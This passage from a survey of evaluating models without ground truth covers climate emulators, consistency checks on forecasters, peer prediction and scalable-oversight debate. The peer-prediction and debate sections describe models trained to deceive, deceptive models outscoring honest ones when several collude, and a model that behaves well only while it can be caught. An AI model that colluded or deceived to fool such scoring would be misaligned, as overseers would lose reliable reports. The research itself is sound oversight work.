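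The original version of ACE2 takes carbon dioxide (CO₂) concentration and ocean temperatures as inputs, and it reproduces the warming over land well. But when Baxter and colleagues held CO₂ constant, the land warming disappeared. Physics-based models still produce about two-thirds of it without any change in greenhouse gases or aerosols, because warmer oceans warm the air that moves over land. CO₂ and ocean temperatures rose together in the training data, so ACE2 could fit the past equally well by linking the warming to either one.

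### Old projections that have come due

Enough time has passed to score some old projections. *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) examined 17 projections of global average temperature published between 1970 and 2007.

"Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections" scores each projection in two ways. The first compares projected and observed warming over time. A projection can do badly on this score even if the model's physics is right, because the modellers also had to guess future emissions. The second score therefore compares the warming per unit of forcing. Forcing is the change in the earth's energy balance due to greenhouse gases and other outside influences. Suppose a model projected 1 °C of warming from a forcing of 2 watts per square metre, and the actual figures were 0.8 °C and 1.6 watts per square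 metre. The projected warming was 25% too high, but the model's ratio of 0.5 °C per watt per square metre was exactly right.

Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observations on the first score, and 14 on the second. The second score is the better test of the physics, but someone who had built a sea wall based on a projection would care more about the first.

RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, concluded that current models are probably "getting things right for mostly the right reasons". That seems justified for the global average, since these projections were made before the outcomes and couldn't have been tuned to match them. They are much weaker evidence that the models get regional climate right. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends* (2025) found that neither physics-based models nor ACE2 nor NeuralGCM reproduced the recent drying of the southwestern United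 States.

By the time a climate projection can be checked against observations, modellers have usually replaced the model that made it. Learned climate models are too new to have a record of projections checked this way.

### Emergent constraints

Researchers also look for something they can measure today that is related, across many models, to something they can't measure yet. For example, they might plot each model's recent warming against the warming it projects for later this century, and fit a line:

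future warming = a + b × recent warming

Suppose models with recent warming of 0.2 °C per decade project 1.8 °C of future warming, and those with 0.3 °C per decade project 2.7 °C. An observed rate of 0.22 °C per decade then suggests about 2 °C. Climate scientists call this an emergent constraint, because the relation between recent and future warming emerges only when they compare many models. Tokarska and colleagues (2020) used observed trends in this way and found that the models with the strongest recent warming were the least consistent with observations.

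The method assumes that the real climate lies near the line, although the line is based only on model results. This assumption is more plausible if the relation has a known physical cause. Without a known cause, the relation may be a coincidence, since there are only a few dozen models, many share code, and researchers can try hundreds of measurable quantities. Among 100 quantities unrelated to future warming, about five would pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance.

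A new generation of models therefore provides a useful check. Schlund and colleagues (2020) retested eleven published constraints on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of CO₂. Nearly all were weaker in the newer models, many of them much weaker. Modellers had changed how they represent clouds, which probably explains most of the decline, but some of the original relations may have been accidental. Watson-Parris and colleagues say the robustness of constraints based on short-term variations is still debated.

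A line fitted to physics-based models may also be unreliable for a learned model. It assumes that past and future warming have the same causes, but a learned model such as ACE2 can match past warming without responding correctly to warmer oceans.

### What learned models do when the oceans warm

Researchers test that response directly by raising sea surface temperature uniformly, usually by 2 or 4 °C, while leaving CO₂ unchanged. Year-to-year variations in ocean temperature rarely exceed 2 °C in most regions, according to *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026), so the larger increases are well outside the training data.

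Physics-based models produce fairly consistent projections. Land warms more than the ocean because its surface is drier. In the tropics, the air several kilometres up warms more than the air near the surface because water vapour in rising air releases heat as it condenses. Global rainfall increases by about 3% for each degree of warming.

Zhang and Merlis (2025), in *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models*, warmed the oceans by 2 °C in three learned models and compared them with AM4, an American physics-based model:

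| Model | Warming over land | Increase in extreme tropical rain, per degree | Warming of the tropical upper air |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM4 | More than the ocean | 4.6% | Strongly amplified |
| NeuralGCM | Close to AM4 | 3.8% | Close to AM4 |
| cBottle | Too weak | 4.5% | Much weaker |
| ACE2 | Warming in some places, cooling in others | 3.1% | Much weaker |

In all three learned models, global rainfall also rose by about the expected 3% per degree of warming. Zhang and Merlis suggest that the models could learn this from today's weather, in which warmer air holds more water vapour and heavy rain follows when there is enough of it. But the agreement comes partly from errors that cancel. Heavy rain should need more water vapour to begin in a warmer climate, and the learned models generally raised that threshold too little, which gives too much rain. They also increased rainfall too little in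 the moistest air.

In *AIMIP Phase 1*, Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment on more models, the same eight that Baxter and colleagues studied. The developers had to leave out CO₂, because a network can use the gas's steady rise as a clock and memorise when particular events happened. With the oceans warmed by 2 and 4 °C, a high-resolution version of NeuralGCM and a model called DLESyM responded much like a physics-based model. Two versions of ArchesWeather warmed, but without the extra warming over land. New versions of ACE2 and cBottle, and a model called MD-1.5, warmed too little over the ocean and cooled over land.

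DLESyM's success may be partly due to how the researchers set up its inputs. It needs a value for ocean temperature everywhere, including on land, where its developers interpolate between coasts. The experiment raised those interpolated values too, so DLESyM received a warming signal over land that most of the other models didn't. Henn and colleagues note that differences in how models fill in values over land don't fully explain the results.

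NeuralGCM has no such help. Zhang and Merlis think its equation solver is important because it carries heat from ocean to land as a physics-based model does. *A decadal hybrid GCM simulation using deep-learning-based cloud and convection parameterization* (2026) describes another hybrid, a physics-based model that uses a neural network for clouds and rising air. Its developers trained the network only on the present climate, but the model still ran stably for a decade in a warmer one.

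### When a simulation supplies the truth

Henn and colleagues acknowledge that their warmed-ocean scenarios have "no definitive ground truth". They use a physics-based model's output as the expected answer, so the test would penalise a learned model that was more accurate than the physics-based one. Judging GraphCast by its agreement with HRES would have had the same problem.

The last column of the table shows that this is a practical concern. According to Baxter and colleagues, physics-based models overestimate the warming of the tropical upper air since 1981 by almost a factor of two, even when given the observed ocean temperatures. If they also exaggerate future warming there, a learned model with a weaker response could be closer to the truth than AM4 and still look worse.

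That defence probably doesn't hold for ACE2. With its normal inputs, it reproduces the past warming of the tropical upper air better than physics-based models do. But when Baxter and colleagues held CO₂ constant, that warming almost vanished too, so its weak response to warmer oceans looks like the same misattribution. They needed this further experiment because the comparison with AM4 can't by itself show whether a learned model has corrected an error or missed a real effect.

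A perfect-model test partly avoids the circularity. Researchers treat a physics-based model's simulation as if it were the real climate, train the learned model on the simulated past, and have it predict the simulated future. The simulated future is the correct answer by definition, even if it describes the earth badly.

ACE2 fails this kind of test as well. One version was trained on historical simulations by SHiELD, an American physics-based model. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (2026) reports that this version predicted cooling over land when the oceans warmed by 4 °C. SHiELD itself could supply the right answer, so errors in how it represents the earth can't explain the failure. *CAMulator* (2025) reports a better result for a network trained on another physics-based model, CAM6. The network followed CAM6 fairly closely with oceans 2 °C warmer, although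 its predictions for northern winter were too cold at both 2 and 4 °C.

A learned model could succeed in one simulated world by luck, so Watson-Parris and colleagues provide three, with climate sensitivities of about 2.3, 3.6 and 5.2 °C. A model that ignored the data and always predicted the middle value would do badly in the other two. Even an ideal model might not get all three right, because the past only partly determines the future.

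*CORDEX-ML-Bench* (2026) uses the same approach for networks that add local detail to coarse climate projections. It trains the networks on simulated weather for 1961 to 1980 and tests them on the simulated climate of 2041 to 2060.

These tests evaluate a training method, so anyone who uses a network trained on real observations has to assume that the method works as well on those observations as it did on simulations. But all the simulated worlds have simplified clouds, for example, and the method might depend on regularities that real clouds don't have.

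Developers can also fix the problem by training on simulations of several climates in which CO₂ and ocean temperature don't always rise together. The historical record can't supply such data because it covers only one climate history. *ACE2-SOM* (2024) describes a version of ACE2 trained on simulations with different CO₂ levels, and Zhang and Merlis note that it does warm more over land. But a network trained entirely on one simulator will inherit that simulator's systematic errors, which leaves much less hope of outperforming physics-based models.

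### How much does agreement count?

Climate scientists defend their projections with several kinds of evidence that agree: basic physics, observed trends, past projections that came true and traces of ancient climates. None is decisive alone, but they are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. Suppose each of three findings is three times as likely if a projection is right as if it is wrong. Together they favour the projection by 27 to 1 if they are independent, but may favour it by little more than 3 to 1 if they all depend on the same assumption about clouds.

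Agreement among twenty physics-based models is much weaker evidence than twenty independent findings, because many of the models share components and have been adjusted to the same observations. NeuralGCM's agreement with AM4 about land warming seems to be stronger evidence, since NeuralGCM uses neural networks in place of all the usual approximations for clouds and other small-scale processes. But both models solve equations for the large-scale flow of air, and those equations may produce the result.

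Evidence from the last ice age is more independent. Chemical traces in sediments and other natural records indicate that about 21,000 years ago, the atmosphere held much less CO₂ and the world was roughly 5 to 7 °C colder than today. A model that is too sensitive to CO₂ simulates an ice age that is too cold. Watson-Parris and colleagues describe how this check helped researchers trace the unusually high sensitivity of one leading model, CESM2, to flaws in how it represents cloud droplets and ice crystals. CESM2 is still one of their three simulated worlds, because the future in a perfect-model test has to be known but doesn't have to be realistic.

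Models built in very different ways can still share an error. Since 1981, summer winds high over the North Atlantic and Europe have changed in a wavelike pattern, alternating between northward and southward trends. On the index Baxter and colleagues used, the change in the ERA5 reanalysis was 3.7 metres per second. Every run of every model, learned or physics-based, produced a smaller change, even though the learned models had trained on the data that contain the trend.

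## Consistency checks when no answer is known

Even when a question will never get an answer, people can ask a model several related questions and check whether its answers could all be true. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning a World Cup and a 40% chance of getting past the group stage. A team must get past the group stage to win, so at least one of those numbers is wrong, whatever happens in the tournament. These checks are the logical counterpart of the conservation checks that meteorologists run on forecasts.

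Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general method for models that may be better than any human judge. It relies on rules of this form:

if P(x₁, x₂, …) is true, then Q(y₁, y₂, …) must be true

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are questions, and y₁, y₂ and so on are their true answers, which nobody knows. P is a relation between the questions, and a person can verify whether it holds. If it does, the true answers must satisfy another relation, Q. The tester finds questions for which P holds and checks whether the model's answers satisfy Q. In the World Cup example, P is the fact that a team can't win without getting past the group stage, and Q is y₁ ≤ y₂. If the model's answers violate Q, at least one is wrong, but the tester can't tell which.

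### Chess, forecasts and bail

The best chess programs play far better than any human, so no human can reliably say whether a program has judged a position correctly. But the rules of chess make some positions equivalent, and a program should rate those positions the same. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, which rates a position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). The rating should stay the same if the board is rotated or reflected, provided there are no pawns and neither side can castle. It should also stay the same if the two players' positions are swapped. When a player has only one legal move, making it doesn't change the expected result, and making the program's own recommended move should hardly change it.

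| Check | Positions | Ratings more than 0.1 apart | Ratings more than 0.5 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board rotated or reflected | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move played | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move played | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Players' positions swapped | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare but could be serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%. Searching eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures only by a factor of three to seven. The researchers also used an evolutionary algorithm to search for inconsistent evaluations, which found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. A low failure rate on random cases therefore provides little assurance if someone may be deliberately searching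 for failures.

The second experiment tested the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on questions about future events. The researchers scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if its score exceeded 0.2. For an event and its negation, a violation is strong if the two probabilities add up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2.

| Check | Strong violations, GPT-3.5 | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
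|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Running totals never fall, and records never get worse | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The third check used questions such as how many people will have climbed Everest by 2028, by 2032 and so on. Bayes' rule requires that P(A given B) × P(B) equal P(B given A) × P(A). GPT-4 was much more consistent than its predecessor on the simple checks but hardly better on the Bayes' rule check. Language models can give different answers to the same question, but this explained less than a fifth of the strong violations.

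The third experiment concerned legal decisions, where even experts often disagree about the right answer. The researchers took the records of 1,560 people who had been arrested, wrote ten versions of each in which the criminal history was either more or less serious, and asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail to the original person but granted it to a version with a worse criminal history. The researchers also tested a smaller model that predicts whether a case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed its prediction, but when they reworded the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions changed to "violation".

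These rates describe language models from 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest.

### Inconsistency as a guaranteed loss

Betting provides a common scale for comparing how serious different kinds of violations are, which counting them does not. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 to an event and 0.5 to its negation, and will bet at those prices. Someone sells the forecaster one ticket for 0.60 that pays 1 if the event happens, and another for 0.50 that pays 1 if it doesn't. The seller collects 1.10, pays out 1 whatever happens, and keeps 0.10. If the two probabilities added up to 0.9, the same person could buy both tickets for 0.90 and be sure of receiving 1. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

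The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a set of probabilities is coherent, meaning that some probability distribution fits all of them, if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it. The economist Isaiah Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, explains why this is useful for testing AI systems. If a computer searches all possible combinations of bets and finds no sure profit, the tester knows that the answers contain no inconsistency of any kind, including kinds that nobody thought to look for. The search is a standard optimisation problem:

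L = the largest value, over all bets b, of the smallest possible profit Σ bᵢ · (oᵢ − pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, oᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and bᵢ is the size of the bet on it, negative for selling. The absolute values of the bets may add up to at most 1. In the example, selling half a ticket of each kind guarantees a profit of 0.05, so L is 0.05.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) shows that L is also the smallest change that would make the probabilities coherent, measured by the probability that has to move furthest. The nearest coherent forecasts to 0.6 and 0.5 are 0.55 and 0.45, each 0.05 away. The right probabilities must be coherent, so at least one of the forecaster's numbers is wrong by 0.05 or more. L therefore sets a minimum for the largest error, but no maximum, and can be calculated without knowing any outcome.

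### Does consistency predict accuracy?

The obvious way to find out is to check consistency first and then wait for the outcomes. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) did the equivalent in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They used 242 questions from prediction websites and 1,000 based on news articles, all settled by the time of the analysis. They combined the questions into related groups and applied ten checks to forecasters built on models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1.

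Their measure is also a guaranteed betting profit, but against a trader whose prices follow a logarithmic rule. For an event with probability p and its negation with probability q, it is

V = −2 · log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The probabilities 0.5 and 0.6 add up to 1.1 instead of 1, which gives a V of about 0.01, the threshold the researchers used for a violation. The probabilities 0.89 and 0.01 are also off by 0.1, but their V is about 0.057, because the same discrepancy is worse when a forecaster is nearly certain.

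The table shows the correlation between forecasters' violations and their Brier scores. Lower Brier scores are better, so a high positive correlation means that the more inconsistent forecasters also tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| P(A and B) is within its possible range | 0.68 | 0.54 |
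| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Same answer after rewording | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Consistency predicted accuracy fairly well overall, but some checks did not help predict it, and on the news questions, forecasters that did better on the negation check tended to be slightly less accurate. Part of the overall correlation reflects general ability, since a stronger model tends to be both more consistent and more accurate. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, had correlations with accuracy of 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets of questions, not far below those for the combined checks. A second measure of inconsistency, based on a statistical test, had stronger correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

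A forecaster that always answers 50% helps explain why the checks differ so much. It satisfies seven of the ten rules, including negation and rewording, without knowing anything. But it fails the rule in the first row, because it gives 0.5 for both events together when the rule requires 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and it also fails the version for three events. By the betting measure, these two checks were the best predictors of accuracy on both sets of questions.

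Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 more recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. For each of 100 combinations of stock and date, they showed each model 60 days of the stock's returns and asked 14 questions, each in a separate session, about the range in which the next day's return would fall. The average guaranteed profit L ran from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Mistral's average means that at least one of its 14 probabilities was typically wrong by about 20 percentage points.

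The more coherent models were again more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. However, a hundredfold difference in L corresponded to only about a 10% difference in Brier score, from 0.197 to 0.216. Daily stock returns are close to unpredictable, so even an excellent forecaster couldn't have scored much better. The outcomes may also have been in some models' training data, which would affect their accuracy scores but wouldn't invalidate the coherence measure.

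Coherence also depends on how people ask. Adding an irrelevant remark to the question, such as a user's uninformed guess of "around 70%", made GPT-OSS-120B up to ten times less coherent. When the researchers put all 14 questions in one message, its inconsistency almost disappeared. A tester who asks everything together could therefore certify a model as coherent even though it will contradict itself when people ask one question at a time. The probabilities of an event and its negation should sum to 1. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-27B's sums were off by 0.122 when it stated its probabilities in words, but by 0.293 when researchers read them from the model's internal probabilities for the first word of its answer. For Jev, which outputs probabilities directly, the figure was 0.064.

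*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) suggests one reason for such differences. Language models first learn to predict text. Suppose that half the writers in the training data believe some claim and half deny it, and that believers tend to write more formally. A model that has learned this perfectly might give the claim a probability of 0.7 after a formal question and 0.3 after a casual one. Both are correct predictions of the text that would follow, but they are inconsistent as answers to the user, because someone could buy a bet on the claim at 0.3 and sell it at 0.7 for a certain profit of 0.4. More data of the same kind wouldn't fix this, since the model already predicts that data correctly.

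### Coherent but wrong

A forecaster can pass every consistency check and still be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of someone who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. That person's probabilities are all consistent with one another. The weather of March 1987, presented as next week's forecast, would pass physical checks for the same reason.

Asking more questions can reveal more contradictions, but a coherent set of false beliefs has none to find. Complete checks also become impractical as the number of logically connected claims grows. Dragonevskiy notes that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Testers therefore usually examine small groups of claims.

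The checks can also be wrong. A river model can fail a water-budget check because the rain gauge is faulty, and a forecaster can fail a rewording check because the two questions don't quite mean the same thing. Fluri and colleagues used GPT-4 to reword questions and reviewed the results by hand, but acknowledge that they may have missed some bad pairs. They also warn that the method doesn't fit predictions that influence their own outcomes. If people cancel a project because a model predicts failure, the forecasts made before and after that decision can differ even if neither was a mistake.

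### Training for consistency

If consistent forecasters tend to be accurate, making a forecaster more consistent might improve its accuracy. A mathematical result supports this idea. Moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent ones, measured by total squared change, always improves their combined Brier score. For the forecaster who said 0.6 and 0.5, the total squared error falls from 0.41 to 0.405 if the event happens and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it doesn't.

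The gain is certain but tiny, and it applies only to the two forecasts together. If the event happens, the change from 0.6 to 0.55 makes the first forecast worse, but the second improves by slightly more. This may be why Paleka and colleagues had little success in practice. They built a system that asked GPT-4o-mini related questions, adjusted the answers to make them consistent, and returned the adjusted answer to the original question. The system became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but didn't reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy.

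Fluri and colleagues got a similar result when they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Strong violations of the negation check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations of the rewording check rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

Dragonevskiy trained small language models by penalising them for every sure profit an opponent could make by betting against their answers. Guaranteed losses from inconsistent probabilities for a statement and its negation fell about a hundredfold, but in half the runs the model settled on uninformative answers, much like a forecaster who always says 50%. Adding a term that rewarded calibration on questions with known answers prevented this without reducing the models' accuracy on their tasks, though this remedy needs some ground truth. In a larger, seven-billion-parameter model, inconsistency almost vanished, but the model became nearly certain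 of most of its answers, and Dragonevskiy attributes part of the apparent coherence to this overconfidence. The training didn't reduce factual errors.

Training on real outcomes seems to be a better way to improve accuracy, and it can also make predictions more consistent as a side effect. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on about 50,000 questions drawn from the news, with rewards based on what happened. The model became more accurate and better calibrated, and its long-term predictions became much more consistent. Andrews points out that violations on the betting measure of Paleka and colleagues fell even though the training didn't directly target consistency.

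The evidence that consistency indicates accuracy comes from models that were not trained to pass the checks. Once developers train a model to pass them, a good score is much weaker evidence of accuracy, just as a closed water budget is uninformative when a correction step forces it to close.

### Paying reporters according to each other's reports

Consistency checks compare a model's answers with one another, whereas peer prediction compares the answers of several reporters and pays each one according to how its answer relates to the others'. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published the original version in 2005. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) illustrates that version with academic peer review. An editor can't observe how good a paper is, but good papers should receive more favourable reports than bad ones.

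Suppose half of all papers are good, and a reviewer likes 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. If Anna likes a paper, there is an 80% chance that it is good, so the chance that Ben also likes it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. If she dislikes it, the chance that Ben likes it is 32%. The editor turns Anna's report into the matching forecast and scores it against Ben's report with the Brier score. If Anna likes the paper, her expected penalty is 0.22 if she says so and 0.35 if she claims to dislike it. Anna therefore does best by being honest, as long as Ben is honest too.

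This works only if the editor knows those percentages, both reviewers accept them, and the reviewers' opinions are related because both depend on the paper's quality. If both reviewers prefer long papers, their reports will predict each other well but be weak evidence of quality.

Collusion also defeats this version. If Anna and Ben agree to recommend every paper, the editor always forecasts a 68% chance of approval, and Ben always approves. Anna's penalty is then 0.32², or about 0.10, less than half the penalty she would expect for reporting honestly.

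Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) doesn't require the organiser to know the percentages. Each person gives an answer and also estimates what share of the others will give each possible answer. The score for an answer is

log(actual share who gave it / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. Suppose 30% of people answer yes, but the average prediction was 20%. Each yes then earns log(30/20), or 0.41, and each no earns log(70/80), or −0.13. People also earn points for accurate predictions. The method rewards answers that are more common than people expected, and honesty pays because people who hold an opinion usually expect it to be more widespread than others do. A person who really thinks yes should therefore expect yes to beat the average prediction.

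Prelec's proof assumes a large group of people who started with the same beliefs and differ only in what each has since learned. A group can still cheat by secretly agreeing on an answer that nobody else expects, since that makes the answer surprisingly common.

### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models. One model, the source, answers a question, and so does another, the target. A third, which the researchers call the expert although it may be very weak, estimates how likely the target's answer is before and after seeing the source's. The source's score is

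log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

If the source's answer raises the expert's estimate from 10% to 40%, the source earns log 4, or about 1.4. If it lowers the estimate to 5%, the source loses about 0.7. The idea is that someone who understands a problem can help predict both the right answer and the mistakes others will make. Subtracting the second term also removes the reward for the reviewers' trick, because if everyone always gives the same answer and the expert knows it, the source's answer doesn't change the expert's estimate and earns nothing.

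The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then trained it again to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. The model regained most of the accuracy it had lost, although the expert had only 135 million parameters and nobody supplied correct answers. This is good evidence that the scores contain information about truth, at least when most participants are honest.

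The scores were less reliable when the expert was stronger. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters and −0.16 with one of seven billion. Qiu and colleagues think that a capable expert can work out the answers by itself, so it gains little from an honest source. Reliability also varied by subject. Across topics within each subject, the correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Anyone using the method would therefore have to test it on questions with known answers to find out where it works.

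Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy for each participant if the others are honest and all share the same starting beliefs. They also prove an approximate version for large, varied groups whose starting beliefs differ. But honesty here means reporting what one believes, so if several models have learned the same misconception from the same texts, each can report it honestly and help predict the others' answers. The same problem of correlated errors made the imitator look better than the more accurate model when people judged both by their agreement with an expert.

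The proofs don't cover collusion. If every participant swapped yes and no, their answers would predict one another as well as before, and an expert used to the swap would give them the same scores. Qiu and colleagues tested a milder case, with one, two or three deceptive models among four participants. With an expert of seven billion parameters, the honest models scored higher when there was one deceiver, but the deceptive models scored higher when there were two or more. With a much smaller expert, of 0.36 billion parameters, the honest models still scored higher against two deceivers, and results were mixed with three. The researchers told the deceptive models to lie but didn't tell them to coordinate, so models that planned a false story together could be harder to catch.

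## Judges weaker than the system they assess

Hurricane forecasters could compare the DeepMind model's predicted tracks with the storms' actual tracks, so they learned that it outperformed them without having to follow its reasoning. When there will be no outcome to check against, someone has to judge the answer itself. Sometimes a judge can do this without being able to produce the answer. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the finished grid in a minute or two. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to make other questions as easy to check, often by having one AI system look for flaws in another's answer.

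### Hiding the answers from the judge

Researchers have to test these methods on questions that somebody can answer, even though the methods are meant for questions beyond anyone's ability. Ajeya Cotra, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), proposed choosing a task at which a model is better than some people and worse than others. The less capable people use the method to try to get reliable answers from the model, and the experts step in only at the end to judge the results. For example, people with no medical training might try to get good medical advice from a language model, and doctors would then grade the advice. Cotra called this "sandwiching" because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups.

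Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version at the AI company Anthropic. People answered multiple-choice questions, first while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant and later alone. Some questions came from specialist exams. Others covered 5,000-word stories that people couldn't finish reading in the five minutes allowed. An answer key replaced the experts.

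| Correct answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than the people or the model did alone, partly because they found ways to check it. On the stories, they asked the model for a quotation that supported its answer and then looked it up. On the exams, some asked about each option in a new chat to expose contradictions.

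Participants were also often confident in wrong answers. On 84 exam questions, their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were correct. The test was easier than real oversight would be, because participants saw the right answer after each question and could learn which strategies worked. The results come from only four people per task. The researchers had excluded one person from each group who did better alone than the model.

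Even if the proposed projects succeeded completely, they would not show what happens once a model is better than every expert. Cotra argues that if the same tools help people at several levels of ability and in several subjects, there is no particular reason for them to fail when the model becomes slightly better than the best human. This extrapolates beyond the tested range, but it seems reasonable for small steps. It would fail for a model that behaves well only while people can catch it, and Cotra accepts that the projects are not designed to reveal such a model.

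### How a debate should work

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei of OpenAI propose a game in which two equally capable AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Both systems see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each system for winning. Once the systems have learned to play well, users can take the opening answer without running the debate.

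The proposal depends on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend every point, while the opponent needs to find only one that fails.

Counting prime numbers shows how this could work. There are 168 primes up to 1,000. Suppose the judge can only add numbers and test whether a single number is prime. Alice claims there are 170, and the rules make her divide that total between the numbers up to 500 and the rest. The correct counts are 95 and 73, so at least one of her counts must be too high. If she says 95 and 75, Bob challenges the 75, and Alice has to divide it in turn. After about ten rounds they reach a single number that Alice has counted as prime, such as 961. The judge finds that 961 is 31 × 31, and Alice loses.

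Checking every number up to a trillion would take a trillion tests, but this debate would take only about forty rounds. The judge can ignore everything Bob left unchallenged, because Bob would have challenged whatever gave him the best chance of winning.

Irving and colleagues show that, in theory, a judge who can only do quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE by hearing from two perfect debaters. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes. If the judge hears from only one system, they can settle the problems in NP, a class thought to be much smaller, whose solutions are easy to check once someone supplies them.

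This works only if Bob can count the primes himself, because he has to know which half of Alice's count is wrong. In a harder problem, an honest debater may be sure that an argument is flawed but unable to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the original theory let the honest side simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. They designed new rules under which the honest side can win with a polynomial number, which grows far more slowly, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many.

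These theorems assume judges who never misjudge the final step. Real judges may reject a sound refutation because it contradicts something they already believe, and Irving and colleagues list this among their concerns.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole picture, and a small neural network acted as judge. One program argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. With six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. With six pixels chosen by the debaters, the honest program won 88.9% of the time. That figure fell to 74.4% when the dishonest program didn't have to name a digit in advance, which suggests that much of the benefit came from making it commit to one answer. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, and it avoided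 a central difficulty because neither program could lie about the colour of a pixel.

### Accuracy with and without debate

Debates in ordinary language had mixed results in the earlier experiments that Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When everyone had the same information, debate often did no better than letting the judge answer directly.

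Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The experimenters choose which answer the adviser defends, and make it the wrong one half the time. Suppose a judge follows the advice 80% of the time, whether it is good or bad. The judge is then right in 80% of the cases with good advice and 20% of those with bad advice, which averages 50%. A more persuasive adviser doesn't change this average as long as the judge follows good and bad advice equally often. A real adviser might be right far more than half the time, so a method that beats consultancy isn't necessarily better than an honest adviser.

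Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for several versions of the test. The topics were ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. By design, about half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic.

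Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser. The gain from debate was statistically significant, but it looks larger than it is because random guessing after the debate would have raised accuracy to about 50%, about half of the improvement. Another group's accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after its members read debates but before they discussed them. That group started above 50%, so a return to chance can't explain its improvement, but the rise wasn't statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

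Discussion then did not improve accuracy. Combining people's separate votes, weighted by confidence, worked better and reached 65.3% accuracy. Individual judges who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time, but only about a quarter of the judgments were that confident.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19. Human judges' accuracy rose by 6.9% with debate and fell by 1.3% with a single adviser.

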